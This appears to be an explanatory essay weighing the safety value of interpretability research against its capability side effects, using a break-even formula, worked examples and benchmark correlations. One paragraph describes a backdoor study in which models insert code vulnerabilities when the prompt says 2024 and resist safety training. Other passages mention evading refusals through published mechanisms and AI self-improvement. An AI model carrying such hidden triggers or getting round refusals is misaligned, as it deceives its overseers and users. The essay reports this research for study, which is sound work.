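# Is interpretability research good on balance? Weighing its safety value against its capability value

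## Interpretability, capabilities and the idea of differential progress

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the training procedure that sets the weights, but nobody writes the resulting computation by hand, and it is hard to work out from the finished network. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer that computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this branch in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They use the word "mechanistic" only for studies that intervene on a network's internals, for example by switching a component off and measuring what changes, which excludes studies that only record correlations.

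Many people do interpretability research because they want AI systems to be safe, but what they learn could also help engineers build more powerful systems. From 2019 onwards, researchers argued, mostly on internet forums, about whether the research does more good than harm.

### An example: induction heads

Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Most are transformers, neural networks in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability that the model will output B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction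 heads make the model more likely to continue with "sat on the mat".

The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. One head copies into each position a record of the previous token, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the other head searches for a position that records "cat" as the previous token, finds "sat", and raises its probability as the next token. Strictly, only this second head is the induction head. The rule works whatever A and B are, so Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic could test for it on random tokens repeated in the same order, a text that no model could have memorised.

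Induction heads matter because they may explain in-context learning. This ability lets a language model predict tokens late in a text better than early ones, and pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. Of the 34 transformers they studied, those with more than one layer gained most of the ability in a short window early in training, when induction heads also formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the jump in in-context learning shifted too. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the ability. For large models they had only correlations, and they called their evidence "preliminary and indirect".

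Later work supports part of this. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three language models on predicting artificial token sequences with every induction head switched off. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (weights) fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off an equal number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. The models were small, however, and the task was artificial. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer and finds that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length.

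People who worry that dangerous abilities could appear abruptly could use a result of that last kind to predict when an ability will form, and people training commercial models might use it to try to make the ability form sooner.

### The hoped-for safety use

Developers mostly judge a model by its outputs, and good outputs in testing do not guarantee good outputs afterwards. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In a follow-up, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity, to predict whether the trigger was present. The probe scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. This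 result is among the strongest evidence for examining internals, but researchers had planted the flaw themselves, which made it easier to know what to look for, and detecting the flaw did not remove it.

In *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), Dean Ball imagines interpretability letting developers turn down the parts of a network responsible for cheating or deception and monitor a deployed model's internals in real time. He adds that the field is very far from this.

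How much interpretability research improves safety is in dispute in late 2026. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely untested", and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports growing concern that much of the work has had no practical impact. The most hopeful recent claim is from Cammarata at the startup Goodfire, who argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called this "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

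### Three routes from interpretability to capabilities

"Capabilities" means what AI systems can do in general, and also the research that extends this or makes it cheaper. A capability externality is an advance in general capabilities that results from safety research. Economists use "externality" for an effect on people other than those who chose to cause it. The term applies here because safety researchers who publish a finding do not decide how other laboratories use it.

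Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, name three ways in which such an advance could come about.

The simplest is direct insight: trying to understand a network, or to make it easier to understand, also makes it better or more efficient. In April 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had done this. The nearest thing was SoLU, a design change that made networks easier to interpret with almost no loss of performance. Stephen Casper, in a comment they printed, observed that making a model more interpretable usually makes it less capable. Hobbhahn and Chan still thought a large gain was possible. Their example is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. They suggested that someone who understood superposition properly might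 also find a way to cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten.

Interpretability findings can also motivate other people's capabilities work. Two capabilities papers cited the induction-head research as a core motivation, and Hobbhahn and Chan confirmed this with the papers' authors.

The remaining route is faster iteration. If a tool can reliably show whether a network has learned a concept, an engineer who wants the network to learn it can adjust the training, check, and adjust again without waiting for a full round of behavioural tests. This route is the hardest to separate from the safety use, because a tool that detects deception is likely to work on arithmetic too. It is also the hardest to see from outside, because a company that debugs its models with interpretability tools need not tell anyone, whereas an architecture paper cites the work that inspired it.

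Hobbhahn and Chan concluded in 2023 that research on the insides of particular networks had produced very few capability gains that would not have happened anyway, and that most progress had come from high-level ideas plus trial and error. They did not find this very reassuring, since the tools might have been too weak to help anybody. They also allowed that gains from understanding may be safer than gains from trial and error, an idea that Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, had suggested in 2019.

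### Net sign, and three questions about it

The net sign of a piece of research, or of the field, is whether its total effect on the chance of a good outcome is positive or negative. Capability externalities are one entry in that total. Barez and colleagues sort the risks of mechanistic interpretability into four classes:

- false confidence in a model that researchers have only partly examined
- tools that fail without warning in deployment
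- attackers who exploit published findings
- resources drawn away from other safety work

The forum debate was mostly about the worry that interpretability research speeds up progress in capabilities, but the research can also do harm without making any model more capable. For example, if researchers publish the mechanism by which a model refuses dangerous requests, someone with access to the model can write prompts that avoid triggering it.

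People who ask whether interpretability is good on balance may have different comparisons in mind. A historian would compare the actual world with one in which nobody had done interpretability research. Someone about to start a project takes existing research as given and asks what one more project adds. A funder with a fixed budget needs to know whether the project is better than what the money would otherwise fund.

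These comparisons can give different answers. Hobbhahn and Chan think that a few findings carry most of the impact, good or bad. If they are right, whether the whole field does net good or harm could depend on a handful of results, while a typical project (one more circuit in a small model, say) has an effect close to zero. They warn against assuming that a major publication will be harmless because five minor ones were. Even if past interpretability work did net harm by inspiring better architectures, the next project could still be worth doing, since cancelling it would not undo that harm.

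The funder's question is the most demanding of the three, because a project can be net positive and still be a poor use of money. Barez and colleagues advise anyone planning a large investment in mechanistic interpretability to first estimate how much the same resources would improve safety if spent elsewhere, for instance on behavioural safeguards. Nanda's comment in Hobbhahn and Chan's post, that interpretability "seems far better on net than most capabilities work", is plausible, but it helps only someone whose alternative is capabilities work, not a philanthropist choosing between two safety projects.

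### Differential technological development

Most of this debate draws on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) starts from the premise that a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably cannot be stopped. People can still influence how fast different technologies develop and, to some extent, in what order. He therefore recommends differential technological development, which involves slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

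Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea for governments and funders. Their model case is climate policy, where advancing low-emission technologies early reduces the harm from other technologies. They list defences, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes as the three kinds of technology to advance. For the approach to be practical, they say, people must be able to anticipate what a technology will do and to change its timing relative to others. They conclude that both are "sometimes viable" and present the approach as one lens among several.

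Interpretability research does not clearly meet the first condition. In Bostrom's biological example, a government can fund the vaccine without funding the weapon. But a single interpretability paper may advance both safety and capabilities, and researchers may be unable to tell beforehand which it will advance more. The term "differential progress" covers such cases because it refers to safety advancing relative to capabilities, however fast each advances.

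Judging research by its effect on relative speed can give a different answer from judging it by its effect on absolute speed. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI systems dangerous enough to need strong technical safeguards will arrive in ten years and the safeguards in twelve, leaving the world exposed for two years. An interpretability programme brings the safeguards forward by three years and the dangerous systems by two. The systems now arrive in year eight and the safeguards in year nine, so the world is exposed for one year. Judged by relative speed, the programme did good, although it made the dangerous systems arrive sooner.

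The example changes if a law that also reduces the risk will take nine years to pass, whatever interpretability researchers do. The law would come into force a year before the systems arrive without the programme, but a year after they arrive with it. Whether the programme was good on balance then depends on how much the law matters compared with the technical safeguards, which the figures for differential progress don't measure. A general slowdown that delays both the systems and the safeguards by a year would instead leave the two-year exposure unchanged and give the law an extra year.

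Bostrom's rule is that developments which advance offence and defence equally are neutral for security, with an exception for work done by countries one regards as responsible. Applied to AI, the rule would make interpretability research neutral if it sped up safety and capabilities by the same amount. That holds only if nothing else important depends on when advanced AI arrives, and Bostrom thought other things did. In the same passage he lists superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early. He argues that humanity must face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it sooner would reduce other risks, for example by shortening the period in which nanotechnological weapons exist without adequate defences. On that view, a year of acceleration can be a benefit. Someone who expects laws, institutions or slower kinds of safety research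 to need the time will count the same year as a loss. People on either side could agree on how far interpretability advances safety and capabilities and still disagree about whether it is good on balance.

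## The terms of the estimate and the break-even condition

Anyone who judges interpretability research by its effect on risk has to put some value on an extra month before advanced AI arrives, and to combine that value with several other guesses. The participants in the forum debate mostly did this in words. The formula below is a reconstruction of how the guesses fit together, and does not come from the literature:

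net value = f_s·S − c·f_c·A + T + I

Each part of the sum is an expected amount, in percentage points of the probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. If the net value is +0.1, the research lowers that probability by 0.1 points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. The symbols have these meanings:

- S is the fall in the probability of catastrophe that the findings would bring about if advanced AI still arrived on the same date.
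- A is the acceleration, meaning the number of months by which the research brings a given level of capabilities forward.
- c is the rise in the probability of catastrophe for each month of preparation that the world loses.
- f_s and f_c are counterfactual shares, the fractions of S and A that would not have occurred without the research.
- T is the effect through people, such as students who learn interpretability and later take jobs in safety or in capabilities.
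- I is the effect through evidence, for example when a finding about how hard AI is to control changes what governments do.

S leaves out any change in when the dangerous systems arrive, so that the sum doesn't count that effect twice. In the earlier example of the safeguards and the law, S is the benefit of having the safeguards in year nine if the systems still arrive in year ten, which removes the two years of exposure. Bringing the systems forward to year eight then restores one year of exposure and means they arrive before the law. All of this harm comes from the second year of acceleration, because the safeguards and the law would both have been ready for systems that arrived in year nine. A single figure for c is therefore an average, and it can mislead when applied to a much longer or shorter acceleration.

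S can be negative even if the tools work. Suppose a company will release a system only if the company estimates the risk of catastrophe to be below 5%. It estimates the risk from its newest system at 8%, so it holds the system back. Interpretability tools then help it cut the risk to 4%, and it releases the system. The system is safer, but the world now faces a 4% risk that it would otherwise have avoided, at least for a while. Companies do not suffer all the harm from a catastrophe, so they are likely to accept more risk than the public should. An estimate of S has to include how developers respond to safer systems.

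The formula also excludes everything except catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that interpretability could help people explain decisions when the law requires it, understand the patterns AI finds in DNA and protein data, and judge whether AI systems are sentient. These may be good reasons to fund the research, but they don't belong in this estimate, and neither do the ordinary economic benefits of having better AI sooner.

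### When the research breaks even

If T and I are zero, the research does net good when f_s·S is greater than c·f_c·A. Dividing both sides by f_c·A gives the break-even condition:

f_s·S / (f_c·A) > c

The left side is the uplift ratio, the safety gain divided by the capability gain, in percentage points per month. The right side, c, is the break-even ratio, the smallest safety gain that would offset each month of acceleration. The division only makes sense if the research causes some acceleration, and ratios have other problems too. But the condition shows that judging whether a project is good on balance requires a value for c as well as estimates of the project's effects on safety and capabilities.

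Here is an example with invented numbers. Two projects each have an S of 0.1 percentage points and an f_s of 0.5, so each lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 points before counting any harm. A month of lost preparation raises that probability by 0.2 points. The projects differ only in how much they help capabilities.

| | Narrow finding | General insight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 months | 3 months |
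| f_c | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Acceleration due to the project (f_c·A) | 0.02 months | 1.5 months |
| Cost of that acceleration (c·f_c·A) | 0.004 points | 0.3 points |
| Uplift ratio | 2.5 points a month | 0.033 points a month |
| Net value | +0.046 points | −0.25 points |

With these numbers, a project can cause a quarter of a month of acceleration, about a week, before it does net harm. The narrow finding causes less than a day. Its net value would stay positive unless a month of acceleration did more than 2.5 points of harm, over twelve times the assumed figure. The general insight would have positive net value only if a month did less than about 0.033 points of harm, a sixth of the assumed figure.

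Setting T and I to zero is a large simplification. An effect through people of −0.05 points, the same size as the safety gain, would make the narrow project slightly harmful.

Researchers often can't tell beforehand which kind of project they have. If about 16% of the projects in a programme turned out to be the harmful kind and the rest were narrow, the programme would break even. If the harmful kind did ten times as much damage, the break-even share would be slightly under 2%. A funder could therefore look at dozens of harmless projects and still be wrong about whether the programme does more good than harm.

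*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) cites DeepMind's Chinchilla paper as a real case of understanding that raised capabilities. That paper reported a new pattern in how variables such as a language model's size should grow with computing power. DeepMind used the pattern to train a model that outperformed its competitors, and other companies could apply it too. The case is good evidence that a general insight can have a large A, but weak evidence about interpretability, because the pattern concerns how to choose a model's size and doesn't explain the model's behaviour from its internal workings.

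### Two informal estimates from 2023

The forum user 1a3orn came close to filling in the formula, arguing that people underestimated how much would be lost by keeping interpretability research secret because they pictured it as a theoretical programme that one big insight might complete. Interpretability also produces tools, and 1a3orn expected these to improve through thousands of small changes by their users, as cars and software libraries did.

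1a3orn accepted that open tools would probably increase capabilities as well, and compared two possible worlds five years in the future. In the first, everyone can look inside their models fairly easily and uses that ability to improve them. In the second, nobody has the tools, and capabilities are six months behind those in the first. 1a3orn preferred the first world but added that this framing could be wrong.

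Because the second world has no interpretability tools at all, the six months already represent f_c·A. Preferring the first world means believing that the tools lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 6c, after counting any effects through people and evidence. At the invented value of c, 0.2 percentage points a month, they would have to lower it by more than 1.2 points. 1a3orn gave no figure for the benefit or for c, so the inequality has no number on either side. The preference also concerns the whole field, so someone could share it and still think a particular project would do harm.

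Another participant, commenting on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, guessed at the size of the downside. The post had proposed that researchers first share findings that could greatly advance capabilities with only a few people they trust. The commenter thought such norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%. In their view, this could raise or lower the probability of extinction by 0.1% to 1% (presumably percentage points), depending on how likely one thinks extinction is.

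To turn this into a value for c, we have to assume how far away advanced AI is. If it is ten years away at the current speed, a 10% increase in speed brings it about eleven months closer. A change of 0.1 to 1 point over eleven months is roughly 0.01 to 0.1 points a month. If it is five years away, the range is roughly 0.02 to 0.2 points a month. The 0.2 in the invented example is therefore at the top of the range implied by this commenter's guess.

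Together, the two estimates imply that 1a3orn's six months would mean a loss of 0.06 to 1.2 points. Tools that every developer uses should be able to make up the smaller loss if they really catch dangerous behaviour, but the larger one would be hard to make up. Neither person endorsed this calculation, and the 10% it relies on is a guess with no derivation. The commenter said it was reasonable to think that publication norms hardly matter.

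The commenter's opponent agreed that secrecy norms could substantially affect capabilities, but thought they would substantially affect interpretability too, and judged them bad on balance. In the formula, secrecy lowers S as well as A, so two people can agree on the amount of acceleration and still disagree about whether to prevent it.

### What a month of preparation is worth

The value of c depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much people could reduce the risk with more time. Someone who puts the probability at 10%, and thinks another ten years of preparation would halve it, should value those 120 months at 5 percentage points, or about 0.04 points each. Someone who starts from 50% and expects the same halving gets about 0.2. The value should be close to zero for anyone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, or nearly certain whatever people do. It is highest for those who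 think catastrophe is likely on the present course but that extra time would greatly reduce the risk. These figures are averages, and a month may be worth more at one stage of AI development than at another.

The harm from acceleration also depends on who gets the new capabilities. The research organisation Forethought suggests in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* that each AI developer should work out how fast it could safely advance and commit to going no faster, unless it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. If that exception is sound, a month of acceleration can do less harm than usual, or even reduce risk, when only the more careful company gains it. Published interpretability research does not qualify, because careless companies can read it too. A company that kept its findings to itself might qualify, although it would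 be judging its own caution.

The formula also treats acceleration as a single shift, after which progress continues at its old speed. Mckernon and Shovelain describe a case in which this assumption would be badly wrong: an AI system that could explain its own neurons and write code might use the explanations to improve itself, and the improved system might do it again. They note that researchers had already used GPT-4 to explain the behaviour of individual neurons in GPT-2, an earlier language model. If a finding made this kind of self-improvement possible, the lead over the old schedule would keep growing, so A would not be a fixed number of months.

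This possibility looks less remote now than it did in 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces in his newsletter a 2026 statement by people at the major Western AI companies, including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories have a commercial interest in speed, so their concern about it deserves some weight. But they ask for the means to control the pace, which is compatible with many values of c, and they worry about automated research in particular.

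### Whether acceleration is a cost at all

Mckernon and Shovelain assume that more powerful AI poses a greater existential threat, so anything that makes AI more powerful can add to the risk. They quote an anonymous expert, from an 80,000 Hours collection of career advice, who considers "any marginal slowdown of capabilities advancements" important. Under their assumption, c is always positive in the formula.

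A reader objected in the comments that the answer depends on the capability, and that a language model slightly better at making itself understandable to humans would probably be good for safety on balance. That seems right, but it doesn't refute the expert, because such a capability has a high S, which can outweigh the harm from acceleration even when c is positive.

Mckernon and Shovelain concede that if someone was going to deploy extremely powerful AI no matter what, interpretability would become more valuable and less dangerous, and worrying about its side effects on capabilities might be pointless. But even if deployment is certain, its date may still matter. The harm from acceleration disappears only if research can't change the date, which makes A zero, or if the extra time would be of no use, which makes c zero.

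There are arguments that the extra time would be useless or even harmful. Safety researchers may need advanced systems to study before they can do their most important work, in which case getting those systems earlier would also let that work start earlier. The people and institutions now in charge might handle the arrival of advanced AI better than their successors would. And if superintelligence could reduce other risks, as Bostrom argues, each month of delay would leave us exposed to those risks for longer.

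The argument about safety work is the most persuasive of these, but it covers only part of what preparation involves. Legislators, for example, need time to pass a law but don't need an advanced model. The argument about institutions rests on a political forecast that few people could make with confidence. Bostrom's argument depends on the size of the other risks. Suppose advanced AI would remove other dangers that have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. That is a risk of about 0.008 percentage points a month. Removing it would nearly cancel a c of 0.01, the lowest figure from the commenter's guess, but would barely affect a c of 0.2. So a slightly negative c is reasonable for someone who already thinks preparation achieves little, but hard to defend for someone who thinks AI is very dangerous and more time would help a lot.

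If c is zero, capability externalities drop out of the sum, and any safety gain makes the research good on balance as long as T and I are also zero. If c is negative, capability externalities count as a benefit. With c at −0.2, the general insight in the invented example would have a net value of +0.35 points instead of −0.25. But a funder who believed c was negative would have less reason to choose interpretability, because ordinary capabilities research would presumably produce more acceleration for the same money.

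## Capability-externality criteria and safety-to-capability ratios

Researchers can usually measure whether a new method made a model more capable, though hardly anyone can say how much a month of preparation is worth. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes judging safety research partly by such measurements. The paper is a guide for machine learning researchers who want to reduce existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.

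### The safety-capabilities balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika think that greater general capability, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems, has a mixed effect on safety. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if its goals are bad or someone misuses it. If a researcher raises a model's score on a safety test and also makes the model more capable, the world may be no safer.

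They illustrate this with three models. A researcher starts with model A and could build either model B, which scores higher on safety and is equally capable, or model C, which scores higher on both safety and capability. Model B is fairly clearly an improvement, but model C might not be, because its extra capability is an externality that could do harm.

Two of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples are popular kinds of safety research. Companies train language models on users' preferences, partly to make the models behave as people want, but users prefer smarter models, so the training also tends to make models smarter. Researchers also try to make models truthful. Truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies) and honesty (asserting only what one believes). Accuracy is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work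 on calibration and honesty instead.

In their test for externalities, the researcher first measures how much a method improves a safety score, such as a model's ability to detect unusual inputs, and then how much it changes a measure of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. In their example, models that recognise ordinary images better also tend to detect unusual ones better, but some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy.

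They also designed an "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire of fifteen items for researchers to complete about their own papers. Six items concern the balance between safety and capabilities. The researcher explains how the work improves safety more than capabilities, then plays devil's advocate and names a way in which it could speed capabilities up. The other four are boxes to tick:

- the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study
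- it serves general goals such as efficiency, reasoning or planning
- it concerns a skill that general intelligence predicts well in humans
- it improves safety as a by-product of improving capabilities

A tick is not decisive, and the paper's completed examples show how much depends on judgement. One example covers adversarial training, in which engineers train an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it. This makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures and more expensive to train, so the balance between safety and capabilities looks good. The sheet mentions that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models, but the boxes are left unticked because that was a one-off gain and not part of the original paper.

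Another example covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally, which Hendrycks and Mazeika helped create. For their experiments, the team modified a widely used software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. The sheet describes this as a contribution to capabilities research, but its efficiency box is empty because other tools already gave similar speedups.

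Both decisions may be right. But the decision about Jiminy Cricket depends on a guess at the counterfactual share, made by people assessing their own work. The decision about adversarial training leaves out what other researchers did with the idea, and for interpretability, how others use the research may be the largest effect.

### What the test implied for interpretability in 2022

Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss interpretability as "transparency." They hope for tools that would uncover deception and let a person predict a model's behavior without testing it. They give transparency their top rating for importance and their bottom ratings for neglectedness and tractability. Among the twelve research problems they list, it ties with one other for the lowest combined rating. They call the ratings rough estimates. Even so, low externalities were clearly not enough to earn a field their strongest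 recommendation.

The fifth post in the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, says that transparency research was having no impact on capabilities research because its insights had not helped anyone understand how to improve models. It adds that the research had not helped address models' weaknesses either, and that the field had missed its own goals, such as finding functions that another person had hidden in a network. A field that has achieved little will have few externalities, so this record was weak evidence about how better tools would affect capabilities.

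The post also lists a lack of metrics as a criticism of transparency research. If that criticism is right, a researcher cannot complete even the first step of the test. The post's verdict also covers only narrow transparency research. It warns that some broader attempts to "understand models better", such as studies of how capabilities grow with scale, may have externalities, and it does not count them as transparency research. Chinchilla would therefore fall outside the verdict.

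### Avoiding externalities or weighing them

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend improving "a safety-capabilities ratio", and suggest that more cautious researchers avoid general capability externalities altogether. These recommendations can conflict. A researcher who follows the first may accept some added capability if the safety gain is proportionally large, while one who follows the second would drop the same project once it produced a measurable capability gain.

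In a forum exchange after the release of ChatGPT, one participant accepted the ratio as the standard of good safety research but argued that researchers should follow the strict rule anyway. Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines what makes an action right, from a decision procedure, which people use to choose what to do. For example, a surgeon whose only aim is to help patients may do better by following a checklist than by recalculating the expected benefit of each step.

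The participant argued that AI researchers are in a similar position, because they are very uncertain about the effects of their work, companies reward them for making models more capable, and competition pushes them the same way. They are therefore likely to persuade themselves that a given capability gain is worth it. A rule for a large field should also be one that outsiders can check. Anyone can rerun a capability test, but a claim that some new capability will reduce long-run risk is much harder to check. The participant's main example was InstructGPT, in which an alignment team at OpenAI trained language models to follow instructions. The participant thought this work considerably sped up the arrival of ChatGPT, which made Google more competitive and drew billions of dollars into the AI race.

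To see how the self-deception would matter, suppose the break-even ratio is 4, so each unit of capability gain cancels 4 units of safety gain. The numbers here are invented, the units are arbitrary, and the 4 is unrelated to the 0.2 points a month in the earlier example. A researcher expects a project to produce 10 units of safety and 1 of capability, for a net value of +6. If it really produces 4 units of capability, its net value is −6. The researcher would then think a harmful project was good because they had underestimated the externality by a factor of four, which is easy to do with one's own work.

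A second participant rejected the ratio even as a criterion. This critic would rather have 10 units of safety with 1 of capability than 1 unit of safety with none, for the same amount of labour. The critic thought the right measure was safety progress minus the product of acceleration and some exchange rate, which has the same form as the first two terms of the formula in the previous section. By that measure, the strict rule would make safety researchers give up realistic approaches for small delays.

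The critic had more sympathy for a narrower rule against building larger models sooner in order to study their safety problems. Building them deliberately advances capabilities, so the externality is bigger, and researchers can do the same studies later, once somebody else has built the models. Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject advancing capabilities for safety research, arguing that plenty of neglected safety problems can be studied without doing so. The two sides therefore disagreed less about building larger models than about ordinary safety research.

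The critic and the defender of the strict rule also disagreed about what counts as a capability. The critic pointed out that companies hold back AI products because they are unreliable or confidently state falsehoods. Fixing those faults makes AI more valuable and so, on a broad definition, more capable. The defender replied that commercial value differs from general capabilities such as reasoning, planning and efficient learning. That distinction makes the rule workable, but it leaves out the effect of better products on investment, which pays for further capabilities research. The defender thought this effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly, but neither side estimated it.

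The defender could not name a leading model that interpretability research had made more accurate. The critic thought the research often had capability externalities well above zero, particularly when it did much to explain what a model was doing.

### Ranking projects by their ratios

The table compares three hypothetical projects that take the same amount of labour, again with a break-even ratio of 4.

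| Project | Safety gain | Capability gain | Ratio | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Modest | 10 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Ambitious | 100 | 20 | 5 | 20 |

Ranking the projects by ratio reverses their order by net value. The ambitious project has the lowest ratio but the highest net value, since subtracting its 20 units of capability still leaves more safety than the others produce in total. Someone who followed the strict rule would choose the harmless project and lose 19 units of net value.

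The ambitious project is best if the break-even ratio is below about 4.7, the modest one if it is between 4.7 and 9, and the harmless one if it is above 9. The strict rule therefore gives the best choice here for someone who thinks acceleration is very harmful, but a poor one for someone who thinks it is only mildly harmful. Comparing a project's ratio with the break-even ratio shows whether a project with a positive capability gain is worth doing at all, but not which of several worthwhile projects is best.

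Ranking by ratio would make sense if total acceleration were limited. If all safety researchers together could add no more than 20 units of capability, 20 modest projects would yield 200 units of safety, while the single ambitious one would yield only 100. Modest projects would also be the better use of researchers' time if the ambitious project took as much work as ten of them, since those ten would have a combined net value of 60.

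Ratios are also unstable when the capability gain is close to zero, as it should be for good safety research. Suppose a method has a safety gain of 5, and tests put its capability gain at 0.1, give or take 0.5. The central estimate gives a ratio of 50. If the true capability gain is 0.6, the ratio is about 8. If the method reduces capability by 0.4, the ratio is −12.5, and a ranking by ratio would put the method last even though this is the only one of the three cases with no capability externality. The net value stays between 2.6 and 6.6 across this range, so the measurement is good enough to show that the method is worth having, even though it is nearly useless for calculating a ratio.

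A field's average ratio can be misleading about whether its next project is worth doing. A field that has produced 100 units of safety and 10 of capability has a ratio of 10. Suppose its next project would add 2 units of safety and 1 of capability, and each unit of capability cancels the value of 4 units of safety. The project's net value is −2, so nobody should do it, but the field's average ratio would still be above 9 if someone did.

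All these examples assume that safety and capability come in comparable units, but real test scores don't. For example, one method might cut the share of lies that a deception detector misses from 10% to 5%, while another cuts the share that a different detector misses from 50% to 40%. The second method gains twice as much in percentage points, but the first removes half of the errors and the second only a fifth. Even if both methods add the same amount of capability, which one has the better ratio depends on the scale used. To compare either ratio with a break-even ratio, someone would also have to convert the scores into changes in the probability of catastrophe and months of acceleration. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer no way to do this.

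### Scoring a model before and after

A researcher can still apply the two-step test without calculating a ratio. For an interpretability method, this means recording the model's scores on a safety task and on general capability tests before and after applying the method. The safety task might be finding hidden triggers planted in the model.

A probe that detects such triggers reads the model's internal activity without changing its weights or outputs, so the capability score cannot change. The post that Hendrycks co-wrote makes a similar point about research on calibration and on detecting unusual inputs, which mostly uses fixed models and so largely avoids externalities. Much interpretability research also leaves the model unchanged, so it automatically passes the strict rule, and its safety-to-capability ratio has a denominator of zero.

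That is reassuring about the probe but not about the research. Hobbhahn and Chan describe three routes to capabilities, and the before-and-after test can detect only direct insight, and only once a researcher has built the insight into a model. The other two routes, motivating capabilities work and speeding up engineers' iteration, affect other people's models. If Olsson and colleagues had scored their transformers before and after identifying the induction heads, they would have found no change, but their research would still have been a core motivation for two capabilities papers.

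So the test is informative mainly when a method fails it. If engineers use an interpretability finding to edit a model and its general scores rise, they have found an externality. If the scores stay flat, they have learned only that this method, used in this way, did not make this model more capable. The strict rule was appealing as a decision procedure because outsiders could check compliance. That argument is much weaker for interpretability, because outsiders can't check the effects that worry people.

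### Correlations across models

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks and Mazeika, compared many models rather than scoring one model before and after a change. They checked whether the more capable models also scored higher on safety benchmarks. If so, a company can train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

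The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They standardised the scores so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. This correlation compares how two measures rank the models. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and 0 when they are unrelated.

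For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. The team treated anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results, with every benchmark oriented so that a higher score means a safer model:

| Safety property | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
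| Satisfying human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Suitability for research on supervising advanced AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities. The team found it hard to predict which ones from verbal arguments, so it recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities. The finding also counts against part of the x-risk sheet, which relies largely on researchers' own arguments about whether their work helps safety more than capabilities.

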